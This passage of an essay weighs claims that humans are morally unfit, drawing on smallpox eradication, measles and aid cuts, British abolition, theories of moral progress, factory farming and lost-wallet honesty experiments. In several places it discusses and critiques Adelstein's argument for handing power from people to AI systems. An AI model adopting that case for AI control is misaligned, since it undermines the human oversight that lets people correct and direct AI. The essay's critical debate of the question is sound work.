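Smallpox is the only human disease that people have eradicated. Edward Jenner introduced a vaccine in 1796, and by the 1950s most rich countries had eliminated the disease through vaccination. In 1958 Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, proposed that the World Health Organization (WHO) eradicate it worldwide. The effort was small and underfunded until 1967, when WHO began an intensified programme under an American doctor, D. A. Henderson. An estimated 10 to 15 million people caught smallpox that year.

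The first plan was to vaccinate at least 80 percent of the population in every affected country. In crowded places this wasn't enough, because the virus could keep spreading among people the vaccinators had missed. In late 1966, William Foege, an American doctor working in eastern Nigeria, had too little vaccine for mass vaccination. Instead, he asked missionaries with radios to report cases, then sent vaccinators only to the places where the disease had appeared or seemed likely to spread next.

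This approach, called surveillance and ring vaccination, became the programme's main method. Health workers searched for people with the rash, isolated each patient, and vaccinated the household and everyone else the patient had met. They then vaccinated a wider ring of neighbours and watched for new cases. If each patient would otherwise infect five people, preventing more than four of those infections leaves an average of less than one new case per patient, and the outbreak dies out. Smallpox suited the method because nearly everyone who caught it had a visible rash, no animal carried it, and vaccination could still protect a person if given within a few days of exposure.

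The United States and the Soviet Union worked together to eradicate smallpox during some of the tensest years of the Cold War. The Soviet Union donated more than 1.4 billion doses of freeze-dried vaccine, which survived tropical heat, while the United States supplied money, equipment and many of the specialists. In India, more than 100,000 workers went from house to house looking for cases. Ali Maow Maalin, a hospital cook in Somalia, had the last naturally acquired case in October 1977 and recovered. A laboratory accident in England killed one more person in 1978, and WHO's member states declared the disease eradicated in May 1980. In the official history, *Smallpox and Its Eradication*, Frank Fenner and colleagues (1988) put the cost from 1967 at about $300 million, roughly two-thirds of which came from the affected countries, most of them poor.

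The campaign also vaccinated some people by force. The historian Paul Greenough (1995) has documented cases in South Asia, including some in which workers broke into homes at night and held people down. Ken Alibek, a former senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that the Soviet Union produced smallpox as a weapon. If he is right, the state that proposed eradication and gave most of the donated vaccine was also preparing to spread the disease on purpose.

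### Measles and the setbacks of 2025 and 2026

Measles vaccination is an ongoing campaign of comparable size. Gavi, an alliance that pays for vaccines in poorer countries, reports WHO's latest estimates in *Measles is making a comeback in some countries*. About 9.8 million people caught measles in 2025, down from 37.8 million in 2000. Deaths fell from about 769,000 to about 72,000, the lowest number in the series. Many cases go unreported, so researchers estimate these totals by combining vaccination and surveillance records with a mathematical model.

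In the same year, 59 countries had large or disruptive outbreaks. Global Issues' *Measles deaths hit historic low* (2026) reports that Canada lost its measles-free status in October 2025, when measles became endemic there again, and that Bolivia, Mexico and the United States lost theirs in November 2026. WHO attributes the resurgence in North America to outbreaks among clusters of unvaccinated people. Cases in the Americas have risen eightfold since 2000, to 73,000, though the region still has less than 1 percent of the world's measles infections and deaths.

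Other recent figures are also mixed. According to allAfrica's *Global Childhood Immunization Coverage Inches Forward Despite Conflict and Hesitancy* (2026), 85 percent of infants completed the basic course against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis in 2025, one percentage point more than in 2024 but one less than in 2019. Burkina Faso's reported malaria deaths fell from around 3,500 in 2024 to just under 2,000 in 2025, according to allAfrica's *Burkina Faso Records Dramatic Drop in Malaria Burden* (2026).

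All this happened while rich countries were cutting aid. The United States, Britain, France and Germany all reduced their contributions in 2025. Adelstein, the blogger who argues for a handoff to AI, writes in *What Happened to Foreign Aid?* that total aid fell by roughly 17 percent. The Trump administration dismantled USAID, the main American aid agency, so abruptly that some patients' treatment stopped overnight. People almost certainly died as a result, but nobody has a reliable count.

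Most of the numbers in the news come from models. Brooke Nichols, a disease modeller at Boston University, runs a tracker of deaths from the American cuts. It stood at about 332,000 when Fortune (2025) reported on it and later passed 787,000. Such a tracker combines an estimate of how many people a programme was keeping alive with assumptions about what happens when the money stops. Its total is only as good as those assumptions, some of which may fail if, for example, a government finds other money for its clinics.

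Forecasts vary even more. *Wealth redistribution policies to mitigate the impact of development assistance defunding* compares two of them. One is 14 million extra deaths by 2030 if the United States ends nearly all of USAID's work, and the other is 9.4 million if aid from all donors shrinks by 11 percent a year. Headlines about the second study have also used 23 million, its total under harsher cuts, as in CIDRAP's *Global aid cuts could lead to 23 million deaths by 2030*.

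Projections can turn into facts as people repeat them. Late in 2025 the Gates Foundation projected that child deaths would rise that year for the first time this century, from 4.6 million to 4.8 million, as Devex's *Child deaths rise in historic reversal, Gates Foundation reveals* (2025) reported. The estimate relied on funding cuts known by 17 October 2025. A few months later News Ghana's *Gates Foundation Warns Child Mortality Rising as Global Health Progress Reverses* reported the extra 200,000 children as having died. But the UN's newest estimates stop at 2024, and Parrou and Kraus describe more recent projections in which the decline is "barely continuing", which is bad but is not a reversal. (The UN's 4.9 million for 2024 comes from a different series, so comparing it with the foundation's 4.8 million for 2025 would be a mistake in the other direction.)

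The cuts have also made the damage harder to measure, and the real toll may take years to establish. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, notes that the official number of people short of food fell from 343 million in 2024 to 318 million in 2025 mainly because fewer countries supplied data.

### Knowledge and money, or virtue?

Suppose two equally devoted doctors work in the same town, one in 1750 and one today. The first loses half of the town's children and the second loses hardly any, but this doesn't make the second a better person. People in the past cared about their children and spent a great deal trying to save them, but for nearly two thousand years the most common procedure European surgeons performed was bloodletting, which did harm. Better food and housing, cleaner water and mothers' education account for much of the later improvement, and families often sought these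 things for their own benefit. Dietrich could add that love for one's own children is one of the preferences he already attributes to evolution. On this view, the fall in mortality reflects what people learned and could afford, and is very weak evidence about their character.

A harsher version of the objection concerns the children who still die. In Norway, 2.5 of every 1,000 children die before age five. If the rate were the same everywhere, about 93 percent of the world's deaths before that age would not happen. Norwegian hospitals are expensive, but WHO's *Progress in reducing child deaths slows* (2026) attributes most of these deaths to causes that cheap, proven measures can prevent. Diarrhoea, which can be treated with rehydration salts and zinc costing a few cents, kills about 310,000 children a year between the ages of one month and five years.

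Children who die of severe diarrhoea today usually die because nobody brought them a treatment that was unknown in 1800. The knowledge that saved most children has made the remaining deaths much harder to excuse, and a critic could argue that people's moral record has worsened even though the death rate has fallen. That goes a bit far, because a packet of salts is cheap but delivering it can require a nurse, a road or a ceasefire. Half of all deaths before age five occur in fragile or war-torn countries, which have only a quarter of the births, though people are responsible for the fighting too.

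The best reply to the first version is that people have to distribute knowledge and money. People had a smallpox vaccine for 181 years before the last natural case. The changes after 1967 were partly technical, but governments that distrusted one another also shared vaccine and reported their outbreaks, and a very large number of workers kept searching villages long after most people there had stopped seeing the disease. The United States and Canada have ample vaccine and money, but they lost their measles-free status after outbreaks because too many people in some communities did not take part in vaccination.

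Sanitation needed cooperation too, though not necessarily kindness. In the summer of 1858 the stench of sewage in the Thames became unbearable inside the Houses of Parliament, and within weeks members had passed a law to pay for London's new sewers. They were plainly helping themselves, but the sewers also protected millions of people they would never meet, because it would have been hard to build sewers that served only the members who voted for them. Rich countries likewise benefited from eradicating smallpox, since they could stop vaccinating their own children once the disease had gone. Even UNICEF, which exists to help children, now appeals to economic prosperity and global security as well as shared humanity when it asks for money.

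Malaria is a better test of concern for strangers, because it poses little threat to most of the countries that pay to fight it. According to Madison365, a study of aid from 2002 to 2021 linked the aid to a 56 percent drop in malaria deaths and a 39 percent drop in deaths of children under five from all causes. These associations don't prove that aid caused the drops, since donors may have favoured countries whose clinics already worked well. Still, decades of spending on bed nets in Africa are hard to explain as self-protection. Although some of that spending bought diplomatic influence, some also looks like ordinary decency.

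### What the record does to the low verdict

The motives behind a health campaign matter if the premise is that people have a bad moral character, since sewers built out of self-interest are poor evidence against it. Motives hardly matter if the premise is that people cannot cope with problems larger than their own group, and the fall in deaths is considerable evidence against that premise. Persson and Savulescu expect minds formed in small groups to manage global problems badly. People with those minds did much better than that against three large problems, smallpox, measles and child mortality, by using institutions and without anyone altering their brains. Dietrich's claim that social reform can't make people good enough also loses some support, since reform changed what people did for strangers, even if it didn't change their feelings.

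The fall in deaths doesn't refute Adelstein's milder claim that people seldom do what is right when it requires a large sacrifice, because health aid never cost donors much. The last two years have probably strengthened his claim. In 2024 rich countries gave about a third of 1 percent of their national income in aid of all kinds, less than half of the UN's target of 0.7 percent. Several of the largest donors then cut even that, although researchers had warned them that many people would die. We would expect this of people who care somewhat about distant strangers and whose help depends on who is in office.

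The fall in deaths from disease barely affects Benatar's argument, because he counts the harm that people do, and most of the victims he counts are animals. If the 7 million young children now saved each year all grew up to eat as many animals as his average meat eater, 1,690 each, they would eat nearly 12 billion in total. Most of these children live in countries where people eat much less meat, so the real number is lower, but it rises as those countries get richer.

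## Have human societies become morally better?

Someone with a low opinion of humanity can accept that violence and disease have declined and still deny that people have improved morally, since fear and self-interest may explain much of the decline. Testing that denial requires an account of what moral improvement is.

The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell, in *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, distinguish moral progress from changes that merely make the world better. If a shift in the environment wiped out a parasite, fewer people would suffer, but nobody would have made moral progress. In AD 212 the emperor Caracalla extended Roman citizenship to all free men in Roman territory, perhaps only to raise taxes and recruit soldiers. Buchanan and Powell count this as moral progress in a weak sense, because people brought it about, whatever their motives. To be progress in their robust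 sense, a change must come from people's moral capacities, such as sympathy and moral reasoning, or improve them. If strong kings and growing markets explain why homicide first fell in Europe, that fall wasn't robust progress. Buchanan and Powell think, though, that many people have since come to believe that killing strangers is wrong.

They identify ten kinds of progress.

| Kind of progress | Example |
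|---|---|
| Better compliance with moral norms | People refrain from murder because they think it wrong |
| Better moral concepts | The idea of sexual harassment gives victims a name for the wrong |
| Better understanding of virtues | Honour no longer requires violence in answer to an insult |
| Better motivation | People feel sympathy beyond their own family or group |
| Better reasoning | People apply basic rights consistently, to women as well as men |
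| Dropping mistaken prohibitions | People accept interracial marriage |
| Recognising real wrongs | People condemn duelling and torture |
| Better understanding of who matters | Europeans come to recognise Africans as moral equals |
| Better understanding of morality itself | Morality is more than a bargain among those who can hurt or help one another |
| Better understanding of justice | People accept duties to future generations |

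Buchanan and Powell assess moral progress only in particular practices. They don't claim that the world as a whole has become morally better, because a gain in one area may come with a loss in another, and there may be no common scale for comparing the two.

### How Britain gave up slavery

Their first example is the decline of slavery, which they date from British abolition. In the 1780s Britain was one of the largest slave-trading nations, and its Caribbean colonies depended on slave labour. In May 1787 twelve men, nine of them Quakers, formed a committee in London to end the trade. Thomas Clarkson gathered evidence from sailors in the slaving ports, and William Wilberforce argued for abolition in Parliament. Olaudah Equiano, who had been enslaved, published his life story in 1789 and toured the country with it. In 1792 about 390,000 people signed petitions against the trade, though most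 of them could not vote. Clarkson estimated that 300,000 people had given up West Indian sugar.

The House of Commons voted that year to end the trade gradually, but the Lords stalled, and the revolutions in France and Haiti made reform look dangerous. Parliament banned the trade in 1807, but slavery continued in the colonies. At the end of 1831 as many as 60,000 enslaved people in Jamaica rebelled. The authorities crushed the rebellion and executed more than 300 people, but the revolt persuaded many politicians in London that slavery could not last. In 1833, after petitions with about 1.3 million signatures, Parliament passed an act to free about 800,000 people. Most had to go on working for their former owners as unpaid "apprentices" until 1838.

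The British government paid slave owners £20 million, about 40 percent of its annual spending, and nothing to the people it freed. Britain also spent decades trying to stop other countries' slave ships. *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (Kaufmann and Pape, 1999) estimates that the campaign against the trade cost Britain about 1.8 percent of its national income a year for sixty years, including lost business and higher sugar prices, and that about 5,000 British people died in it. The 1.8 percent is more than five times the share of national income that rich countries gave in foreign aid in 2024.

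The best-known argument that self-interest explains abolition is in the historian Eric Williams's *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), which argued that Britain gave up slavery when the plantations were in decline and a new class of manufacturers wanted free trade more than protected sugar. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the plantations were not declining in 1807, when Britain banned the slave trade. The British Caribbean had a larger share of Britain's trade then than before the campaign against the slave trade began. In the first months of that campaign, more than 10,000 people in Manchester signed a petition against the trade, even though the town of about 50,000 made money from slave-grown cotton and from selling goods to slave traders.

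Eric Williams's explanation works better for the 1830s, when many planters were in debt and rebellions were making slavery expensive to defend. Self-interest also helped with timing. In 1806 abolitionists got Parliament to ban much of the slave trade by presenting the ban as a way to hurt France in wartime, and they deliberately said little about humanitarian reasons. But people with nothing to gain from abolition had to want it before anyone could disguise it as strategy. Buchanan and Powell similarly conclude that economic motives may have played a part, but that the abolitionists' moral appeals, made against strong vested interests, probably account for some of their success.

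Kaufmann and Pape think many antislavery campaigners cared less about a worldwide human community than about cleansing their own society of sin. Britain's opposition to slavery also had limits. Its mills kept spinning cotton grown by American slaves, and in 1846 Parliament began to remove the extra duty on slave-grown foreign sugar.

Abolition was a large sacrifice for strangers, which counts against Adelstein's claim that people have little moral motivation. However, Kaufmann and Pape chose it because it was the most expensive example they could find in modern history, so it shows that people can make such sacrifices but not that they often do.

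### Votes, torture and equality before the law

Other reforms cost less money but required people to give up power. In 1893 New Zealand became the first self-governing country to let women vote in national elections. In Switzerland, men had to approve women's suffrage in a referendum. About two-thirds of those who voted rejected it in 1959, and about two-thirds accepted it in 1971. Many of the same men must have voted both times. Opinion shifted this much in only twelve years, without any genetic change or threat of punishment.

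Courts in much of Europe used torture to obtain confessions until the eighteenth century. Most European states abolished it over about the next hundred years, and most of the world's governments have since joined the 1984 UN convention against torture. Many of them still torture people but usually deny it, which suggests that the norm has changed more than the conduct. Some countries that considered themselves enlightened were also slow to establish legal equality. English law did not clearly treat rape within marriage as a crime until 1991. Roughly a third of countries still punish sex between people of the same sex.

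### Williams on unrecognised wrongs

These reforms suggest that people once did terrible things while thinking themselves decent. In *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, Evan Williams (2015) argues that we are probably doing the same. He defines a moral catastrophe as serious wrongdoing that affects people on a large scale and involves many members of society. Slavery meets this definition, and he extends some of the blame for it to people who merely bought goods that slaves produced.

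Williams's first argument is an induction from history. Crusaders, conquistadors and slave owners often believed they were doing right. Nearly every past society practised oppressive discrimination, launched needless wars or exploited foreigners, and approved of torture. The Romans thought themselves civilised because they had abolished human sacrifice, which was real progress, but they still crucified people and kept slaves, and they couldn't see how much progress remained. Williams argues that we are in much the same position and probably have serious blind spots too. He allows that some generation may eventually get everything right, but he expects that generation's parents to have got nearly everything right, and our parents grew up with racial segregation.

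His second argument starts from the many ways we could go wrong morally. We may be mistaken about animals, abortion, prisons, world poverty or our duties to future people, and on some of these questions we could err in either direction. Suppose that for each of 15 independent questions, we are 95 percent sure we are not making a catastrophic mistake. The probability that we are avoiding such a mistake on all of them is 0.95 to the power of 15, or about 46 percent. So we should think it slightly more likely than not that we are making at least one, even though we are confident about each question.

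The result depends on the questions being independent. If our answers all came from one method of moral reasoning, they might be right or wrong together, and in the extreme case the chance of any mistake would be only 5 percent. Williams points out that some mistakes exclude each other, such as punishing criminals too much and too little, which raises the chance. He also thinks that 15 questions and a 5 percent chance of error on each are both low estimates. The exact number matters less than the fact that small chances of error add up across many questions.

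Neither argument requires bad intentions. Williams judges human conduct harshly but is fairly mild about human motives, because he blames the great wrongs largely on blind spots. He recommends that people correct their errors faster, in what he calls a "War on Our Own Backwardness", and is willing to spend on it as countries spend on wars. He wants better education, more conversation between philosophers and scientists, savings to pay for reforms, and laws that later generations can easily change. He warns against laws that are hard to change with the example of the Corwin Amendment, which the US Congress passed in 1861 to stop the federal government from ever abolishing slavery, but which the states never ratified.

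### Adelstein's use of the argument

Adelstein takes the same evidence as a reason to transfer power to AI. In his Bentham's Bulldog essay on the subject, he quotes Williams's challenge to name a past society without such wrongs, and says it would be suspicious if ours were the first. He thinks AIs that reflected carefully and decided on openly moral grounds would be less likely to drift into an atrocity. He also says past societies with AI advisers would probably have avoided some of their worst errors but still made many others.

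But Williams's argument makes a better case for AI advice than Adelstein allows, because a wise adviser could help people who do wrong out of ignorance. To justify AI control, Adelstein still needs his separate claim that people would ignore good advice. The history of slavery gives that claim some support. Gregory of Nyssa, a Christian bishop, condemned slaveholding outright in the fourth century, about 1,400 years before the London committee met, and his readers went on owning slaves.

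In a Bentham's Bulldog post that borrows Williams's title, Adelstein explains that he believes an ongoing catastrophe is possible mostly because he thinks one is happening on the farms that produce nearly all our meat. People have heard the case against those farms for decades, so the farms are good evidence that people are weakly motivated to end wrongs they know about, but poor evidence that they fail to recognise wrongs.

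### How long errors last

Williams's induction is based on past moral errors but leaves out their correction. People later recognised every error on his list without a wiser species to tell them. We could infer from the same history that human societies tend to find and correct their worst mistakes. Both inferences may be right, so the useful question is how quickly societies make these corrections.

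Suppose a society starts making two new grave errors each century and takes ten centuries to end each one. Over the long run, it will be making about 20 at any time. If it ended each error after one century, it would be making only about two. Halving the rate of new errors would halve the total, and so would ending each error twice as fast. Williams would probably still be right that the faster society is making some grave error at any given moment, because if errors arrive at random, the chance that it is making none is only about 14 percent. But it would do about a tenth as much harm as the slower one.

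The same arithmetic applies to any ruler that replaced us. One that made one grave error a century but never corrected any would have ten under way after a thousand years, while the faster human society would still average two. Adelstein accepts much of this. He wants AIs that keep revising their values, and he says an early handoff should ideally include a legal process for people to take power back. His case therefore depends as much on AIs being good at noticing their mistakes as on their making few.

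The obvious objection is that human societies have been terribly slow to correct their wrongs, and many victims died before the correction came. The earliest written laws already regulate slavery. After the London campaign against the slave trade began, British ships carried more than half a million more captives before the ban of 1807. Brazil abolished slavery only in 1888, and Mauritania only in 1981.

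History may also make moral errors look quicker to correct than they are. We can time only the errors that people have already recognised, so the longest-lasting ones are missing from the sample. Many corrections also depended on victims who could speak or act for themselves. Equiano wrote a book, the rebels in Jamaica burned plantations, and women organised for the vote. Animals and people not yet born can do none of this, so errors about them will probably last longer.

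Still, moral correction shows some signs of speeding up. Women gained the vote in most of the world within about a century, after thousands of years in which hardly any state had given it to them. If corrections now take decades instead of millennia, the past is a poor guide to how many errors people will leave in place. But a few quick reforms don't establish a general rule, and the treatment of animals suggests a different one.

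### Animals, forced labour and democracy

People killed 87.9 billion land animals for food in 2024, according to Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2026). That was 1.85 percent more than in 2023, while the human population grew by 0.87 percent. At that rate, the number of animals killed each year would double in about 38 years. Benatar's 2015 paper gave a figure of 63 billion. The total has risen continuously for six decades, according to Our World in Data's *More than 80 billion land animals are slaughtered for meat every year*, and it excludes the male chicks that the egg industry kills.

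Most of these animals live in confinement. Green Queen, a trade news site, cites a Sentience Institute estimate that 74 percent of farmed land animals are in factory farms, about 23 billion at any one time, or nearly three for every person alive. Fish probably outnumber them, but governments record fish by weight, so the numbers are very uncertain. *If Humans Were Killed at the Same Rate as Animals for Food*, from the advocacy newsletter Vegan Horizon, cites estimates of 86 to 180 billion farmed fish killed in 2022 and 1.1 to 2.2 trillion wild fish caught each year.

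How bad this is depends on how much animals matter. Williams calculates that if pigs were even a hundredth as conscious as humans, and the wrong of killing were proportional, killing a hundred million American pigs a year would be a catastrophe. Even if killing a farm animal were only a hundred-thousandth as bad as killing a person, the 87.9 billion deaths worldwide each year would be as bad as about 879,000 human deaths, more than the roughly 700,000 deaths each year from homicide and organised violence. This calculation leaves out the suffering before slaughter, which many critics consider the greater wrong. Anyone who gives animals no moral weight can dismiss the calculation, but that position is hard to defend while supporting laws against torturing dogs.

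Part of the increase reflects rising incomes and a shift from beef to chicken, since one cow supplies as much meat as well over a hundred chickens. Some laws have also improved conditions. In 2012, for example, a European Union ban on the smallest, barren cages for hens took effect. Still, factory farming is the strongest evidence against moral progress. Parliament had ended the British slave trade twenty years after the London committee first met. By contrast, the number of animals killed each year has grown several times over since Peter Singer published *Animal Liberation*, the best-known case against factory farming, in 1975.

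Slavery survives in other forms. *Global Estimates of Modern Slavery* (2022), by the International Labour Organization (ILO, a UN agency), Walk Free and IOM, puts the number of people in forced labour in 2021 at 27.6 million, or 3.5 in every thousand, up slightly from 3.4 in 2016. It counts another 22 million people in forced marriages. These are still the current estimates. i24NEWS's *Beyond the history books* (2026) reports that children in Mauritania still inherit slavery from their mothers. A later ILO summary (2025) mistakenly gives the rate of forced labour as 3.5 per cent, ten times too high. It also reports a steep fall in child labour since 1995, so the lack of progress on forced labour isn't typical of all abuses at work.

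The share of the world's population in forced labour is much smaller now than before abolition. In about 1860, the United States and Russia alone held roughly 27 million slaves and privately owned serfs, close to the number of people in forced labour worldwide today. The world had about 1.3 billion people then, so those two groups made up about 21 in every thousand, six times the present rate of forced labour. Forced labour is also illegal almost everywhere now, whereas in 1860 governments enforced the owners' rights. This progress is large but seems to have stalled. Poverty can't be the whole explanation, because high-income countries have a higher rate (4.4 per thousand) than the world average.

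Democracy is declining. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) tracks it in nearly every country, using ratings by thousands of scholars and other experts. It finds that 74 percent of people lived in autocracies in 2025, up from 50 percent in 2005. The level of democracy the average person experiences has fallen back to its 1978 level, and the United States is no longer classed as a liberal democracy, for the first time in more than 50 years. Torture has become substantially worse in 33 countries over the past decade.

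The 1978 date comes from weighting countries by population. If every country counts equally, the global level of democracy is back to where it was in 1995. Most of the rise in the share of people living under autocracy comes from India, which has nearly 18 percent of the world's population and which the experts now rate as an autocracy. There were 36 democracies 50 years ago, 95 in 2016, and 87 today. The ratings may also reflect the experts' mood. Andrew Little and Anne Meng argued in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024) that more objective measures, such as how often rulers lose elections, showed little global decline over the previous decade.

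Even a moderate decline matters for the argument about correction. Nord and colleagues find that freedom of expression has declined most, deteriorating in 44 countries since 2015. The abolitionists needed presses, public meetings and petitions. A society that silences its critics will be slower to stop existing wrongs, even if it commits no new ones for a while.

Some writers think that evolved loyalty to our own group firmly limits moral progress. Brownstein and Kelly (2019) explain in *Buchanan & Powell, 'The Evolution of Moral Progress'* that the book is largely a reply to these writers. Buchanan and Powell describe concern for outsiders as a "luxury good", which is likely to become widespread and stable only in very favourable conditions. It can shrink again when life becomes harsh, or when enough people believe that life has become harsh. Progress is therefore reversible, as the recent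 figures suggest, but people can also promote it by changing the conditions.

### Grading the past by our own standards

All of this assumes that we can tell moral progress from mere change. A sceptic can reply that every age approves of its own values, so every age will see history as improvement towards them. If moral opinion changed at random, the views of 1900 would still usually be closer to ours than those of 1500, because opinion would have had less time to change. We would look back and see steady improvement, and so would people in any other century, even if nobody had learned anything.

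The philosopher Michael Huemer argues in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skeptics* (2016) that many societies have moved in the same direction over the centuries, towards equal moral status, respect for individuals, and less violence and coercion. If values changed at random in different societies, they should drift apart. Evolution doesn't obviously predict the convergence either, because it favours loyalty to one's own group. Huemer thinks the best explanation is that people have gradually recognised moral truths that hold whatever anybody believes. An advantage of starting from the convergence is that he doesn't have to assume liberal values are correct.

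The main weakness of Huemer's argument is that the societies were not independent. European empires spread their laws by force, and Germany and Japan adopted liberal constitutions after losing a war. Convergence may also have little to do with truth. Jeroen Hopster argued in *Explaining Historical Moral Convergence* (2020) that ordinary social and psychological processes can account for the trend. Buchanan and Powell's account of security and inclusiveness is one such explanation, since it would explain the trend equally well whether or not inclusive values were true. Societies also converge on practices that few philosophers would credit to moral insight, such as eating more chicken. The recent decline of democracy is a smaller problem for Huemer because his argument covers centuries, but a lasting decline would be a larger one.

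A more modest answer measures improvement by standards people already held, without assuming moral truths of Huemer's kind. Slave traders already believed that it was wrong to kidnap innocent people, at least when the victims were English. Witnesses for the trade also told Parliament that captives were comfortable and cheerful on the voyage, but Clarkson's evidence showed otherwise. People who gave up the trade after learning the facts and applying their own principle consistently had improved by their own standard. Buchanan and Powell likewise avoid measuring progress against a fixed and final moral code. Consistency can't settle everything, though, because someone who notices that we protect dogs but not pigs could restore consistency by protecting neither.

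The sceptic's objection is also a problem for anyone who cites past crimes to show that humans are unfit to rule. Williams must use present values to count slavery and crucifixion as errors, and Adelstein relies on the same list. That list is evidence that the Romans were wrong only if our values are better than theirs. If our values are good enough to recognise those errors, people have learned something important since the Romans, although 87.9 billion animals a year is a reason to doubt that they have learned enough.

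## Are people as selfish and cruel as these arguments assume?

Laws and customs can improve while the people living under them stay much the same. Dietrich believes something like this. He writes that humans are "genetically hardwired to be immoral", although he immediately adds that they are hardwired to be moral too. Checking his claim requires looking at the biology he relies on and at what people do when behaving badly would be easy and profitable.

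### Stepfathers, rape and evolution

One of Dietrich's main examples comes from *Homicide* (1988), by the psychologists Martin Daly and Margo Wilson. He says that having a stepfather is the best predictor of whether a child will suffer abuse or die from it. He compares stepfathers with male langurs, monkeys that take over a troop and kill the infants of the previous dominant male. Daly and Wilson later calculated that Canadian stepfathers had beaten children under five to death at about 120 times the rate of genetic fathers.

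Newer work confirms that the risk is higher, but finds a much smaller difference. Gavin Nobes and colleagues (2019) reexamined the British evidence with updated records and found that stepfathers killed young children at about 16 times the rate of genetic fathers. Stepfathers tend to be younger, and young men are more violent, so adjusting for age reduced this to about six times. Children over four were at no extra risk. Adoptive parents aren't related to their children either, yet Marinus van IJzendoorn and colleagues (2009) found no raised risk of maltreatment in Dutch adoptive families. Defenders of the evolutionary account fairly reply that agencies screen adopters and that adopters badly want a child, but this means that wanting the child can make up for the missing genes.

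Daly and Wilson think parents evolved to care most about their own offspring, and that violence is a harmful by-product of weaker attachment to stepchildren. They never claimed that men evolved to kill stepchildren, in the way that langurs may have evolved to kill infants. Such killings are also very rare, even though the ratio is huge. In the Canadian figures, stepfathers killed roughly 320 of every million young stepchildren a year, or about 0.03 percent.

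On rape, Dietrich cites *A Natural History of Rape* (2000), by Randy Thornhill and Craig Palmer. He points out that most victims are young women of reproductive age, and that rape occurs in every human society and in many other animals. He concludes that it is either an adaptation or a by-product of adaptations for mating. Thornhill and Palmer disagreed about which. The biologists Jerry Coyne and Andrew Berry replied to the book in *Nature* that girls under 11, who can't conceive, made up 29 percent of victims in an American survey but only about 15 percent of the female population. They also objected that the by-product version is almost impossible to test. The same claim could be made about chess, which is presumably a by-product of evolved abilities too. The anthropologist Kim Hill estimated the effects of rape on a man's reproduction among the Ache, a people of Paraguay who lived by hunting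 and gathering, and found that the harm outweighed the benefit by about ten to one.

Whether or not Thornhill and Palmer were right about the origins of rape, they thought teaching could help prevent it. They proposed that young men take a course on the evolution of male sexuality before getting a driving licence. Dietrich cites their book but says education won't work. According to the US government's survey of crime victims, the rate of rape and sexual assault against women and girls fell by 58 percent between 1995 and 2010, which is too short a period for evolution to explain the decline.

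### Why an evolved tendency can change

In *Beyond Biofatalism*, the philosopher Gillian Barker describes the view, common among some evolutionary psychologists, that evolved human nature limits what societies can be like and that scientists can discover those limits. This view is hard to apply to violence because evolved responses usually depend on conditions. Skin evolved to darken in strong sunlight, for example, so it stays pale in people who work underground. A claim that people evolved to be violent is incomplete without details of when, towards whom, and how much.

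The anthropologist Richard Wrangham, who thinks much human violence has evolutionary roots, makes the same point about emotions in Edge's *The Evolution of Cooking*. He says they vary with context, and once you know them better, "you can arrange the context". In *The Goodness Paradox* (2019) he separates reactive aggression, such as losing one's temper in a bar, from proactive aggression, which people plan. Friedemann, in *Review of Wrangham's The Goodness Paradox*, quotes him on how seldom humans fight within their own communities compared with chimpanzees, which do so hundreds of times as often. But humans are unusually good at planned aggression, which includes ambushes, executions and war.

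In the 1980s, the most aggressive males of a baboon troop in Kenya fought their way to a tourist lodge's rubbish dump, ate infected meat and died of tuberculosis. The remaining males were gentler, and Robert Sapolsky and Lisa Share (2004) reported that the troop was still unusually peaceful a decade later, after all those males had gone and new ones had joined from elsewhere. Apparently the newcomers learned the troop's gentler behaviour. One troop is a tiny sample, but it's enough to show that the level of aggression in an aggressive species can change.

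### Seventeen thousand lost wallets

Surveys are a poor way to find out whether people are honest, because dishonest people may lie in their answers. Alain Cohn, Michel Maréchal, David Tannenbaum and Christian Zünd (2019) tested honesty with lost wallets instead. Their assistants walked into banks, hotels, museums, police stations and other places in 355 cities in 40 countries, told an employee that they had found a wallet in the street, asked the employee to deal with it, and left. Each wallet was a transparent case holding a key, a shopping list and business cards with an email address. Some also held the equivalent of about $13. The team handed in more than 17,000 wallets and counted how many employees emailed the supposed owner.

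About 40 percent of employees wrote to the owner when the wallet held no money, and 51 percent wrote when it held some. In the United States, Britain and Poland, the team also tested wallets holding about $94. In those countries, 46 percent wrote when there was no money, 61 percent when there was the small sum and 72 percent when there was the large one. Removing the key, which matters only to the owner, made people less likely to write. Cohn's team concluded that employees cared about the owner and also didn't want to feel like thieves. *Randomized studies in China show that studying and promoting civic honesty needs to consider local norms* sums up this explanation as "altruistic concern and theft aversion".

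Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching site at the University of Texas, points out that the employees received the wallet from someone who had apparently chosen not to keep it, which may have prompted them to be honest too. The rates could therefore be higher than they would be for a wallet found lying on a path. This might also explain part of the effect of money, since a stranger who hands in cash sets a better example than one who hands in a shopping list.

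Email turned out to be a doubtful measure in some places. China came last in the original study. When researchers repeated the experiment there, only about 27 percent of employees emailed the owner, but about 78 percent of the wallets were kept safe and recovered. The researchers linked safekeeping to collectivism, a culture's emphasis on the group over the individual. *A bizarre failure in the review process at PNAS* (2024) quotes criticism from three members of the original team, Tannenbaum, Marechal and Cohn, who say that the link comes from an error in the statistical analysis and disappears once the error is corrected. Their criticism doesn't change the number of wallets recovered, so the low email rate still doesn't show that Chinese employees are thieves.

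Half of the employees in the main experiment didn't send an email, so the results don't show that people are reliably honest. But if people were as selfish as these arguments assume, more money should have meant less honesty, and the opposite happened in nearly every country. The results conflict less with Adelstein's view that people rarely make large sacrifices for moral conclusions that don't move them, because an email takes only a minute or two and it is easy to imagine somebody searching for their key.

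### What people do in games for money

Economists have also tested honesty by paying people to lie. In a typical experiment, you roll a die in private, so nobody can catch you lying, and receive more money for reporting a higher number. If everyone were honest, the average report would be 3.5, and if everyone reported whatever paid most, it would be 6. Johannes Abeler, Daniele Nosenzo and Collin Raymond (2019) combined 90 such studies with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries, and found that people gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. In the die game, that would mean an average report of just over 4. Dietrich is right that almost everyone has lied at some time, but people lie much less than they could.

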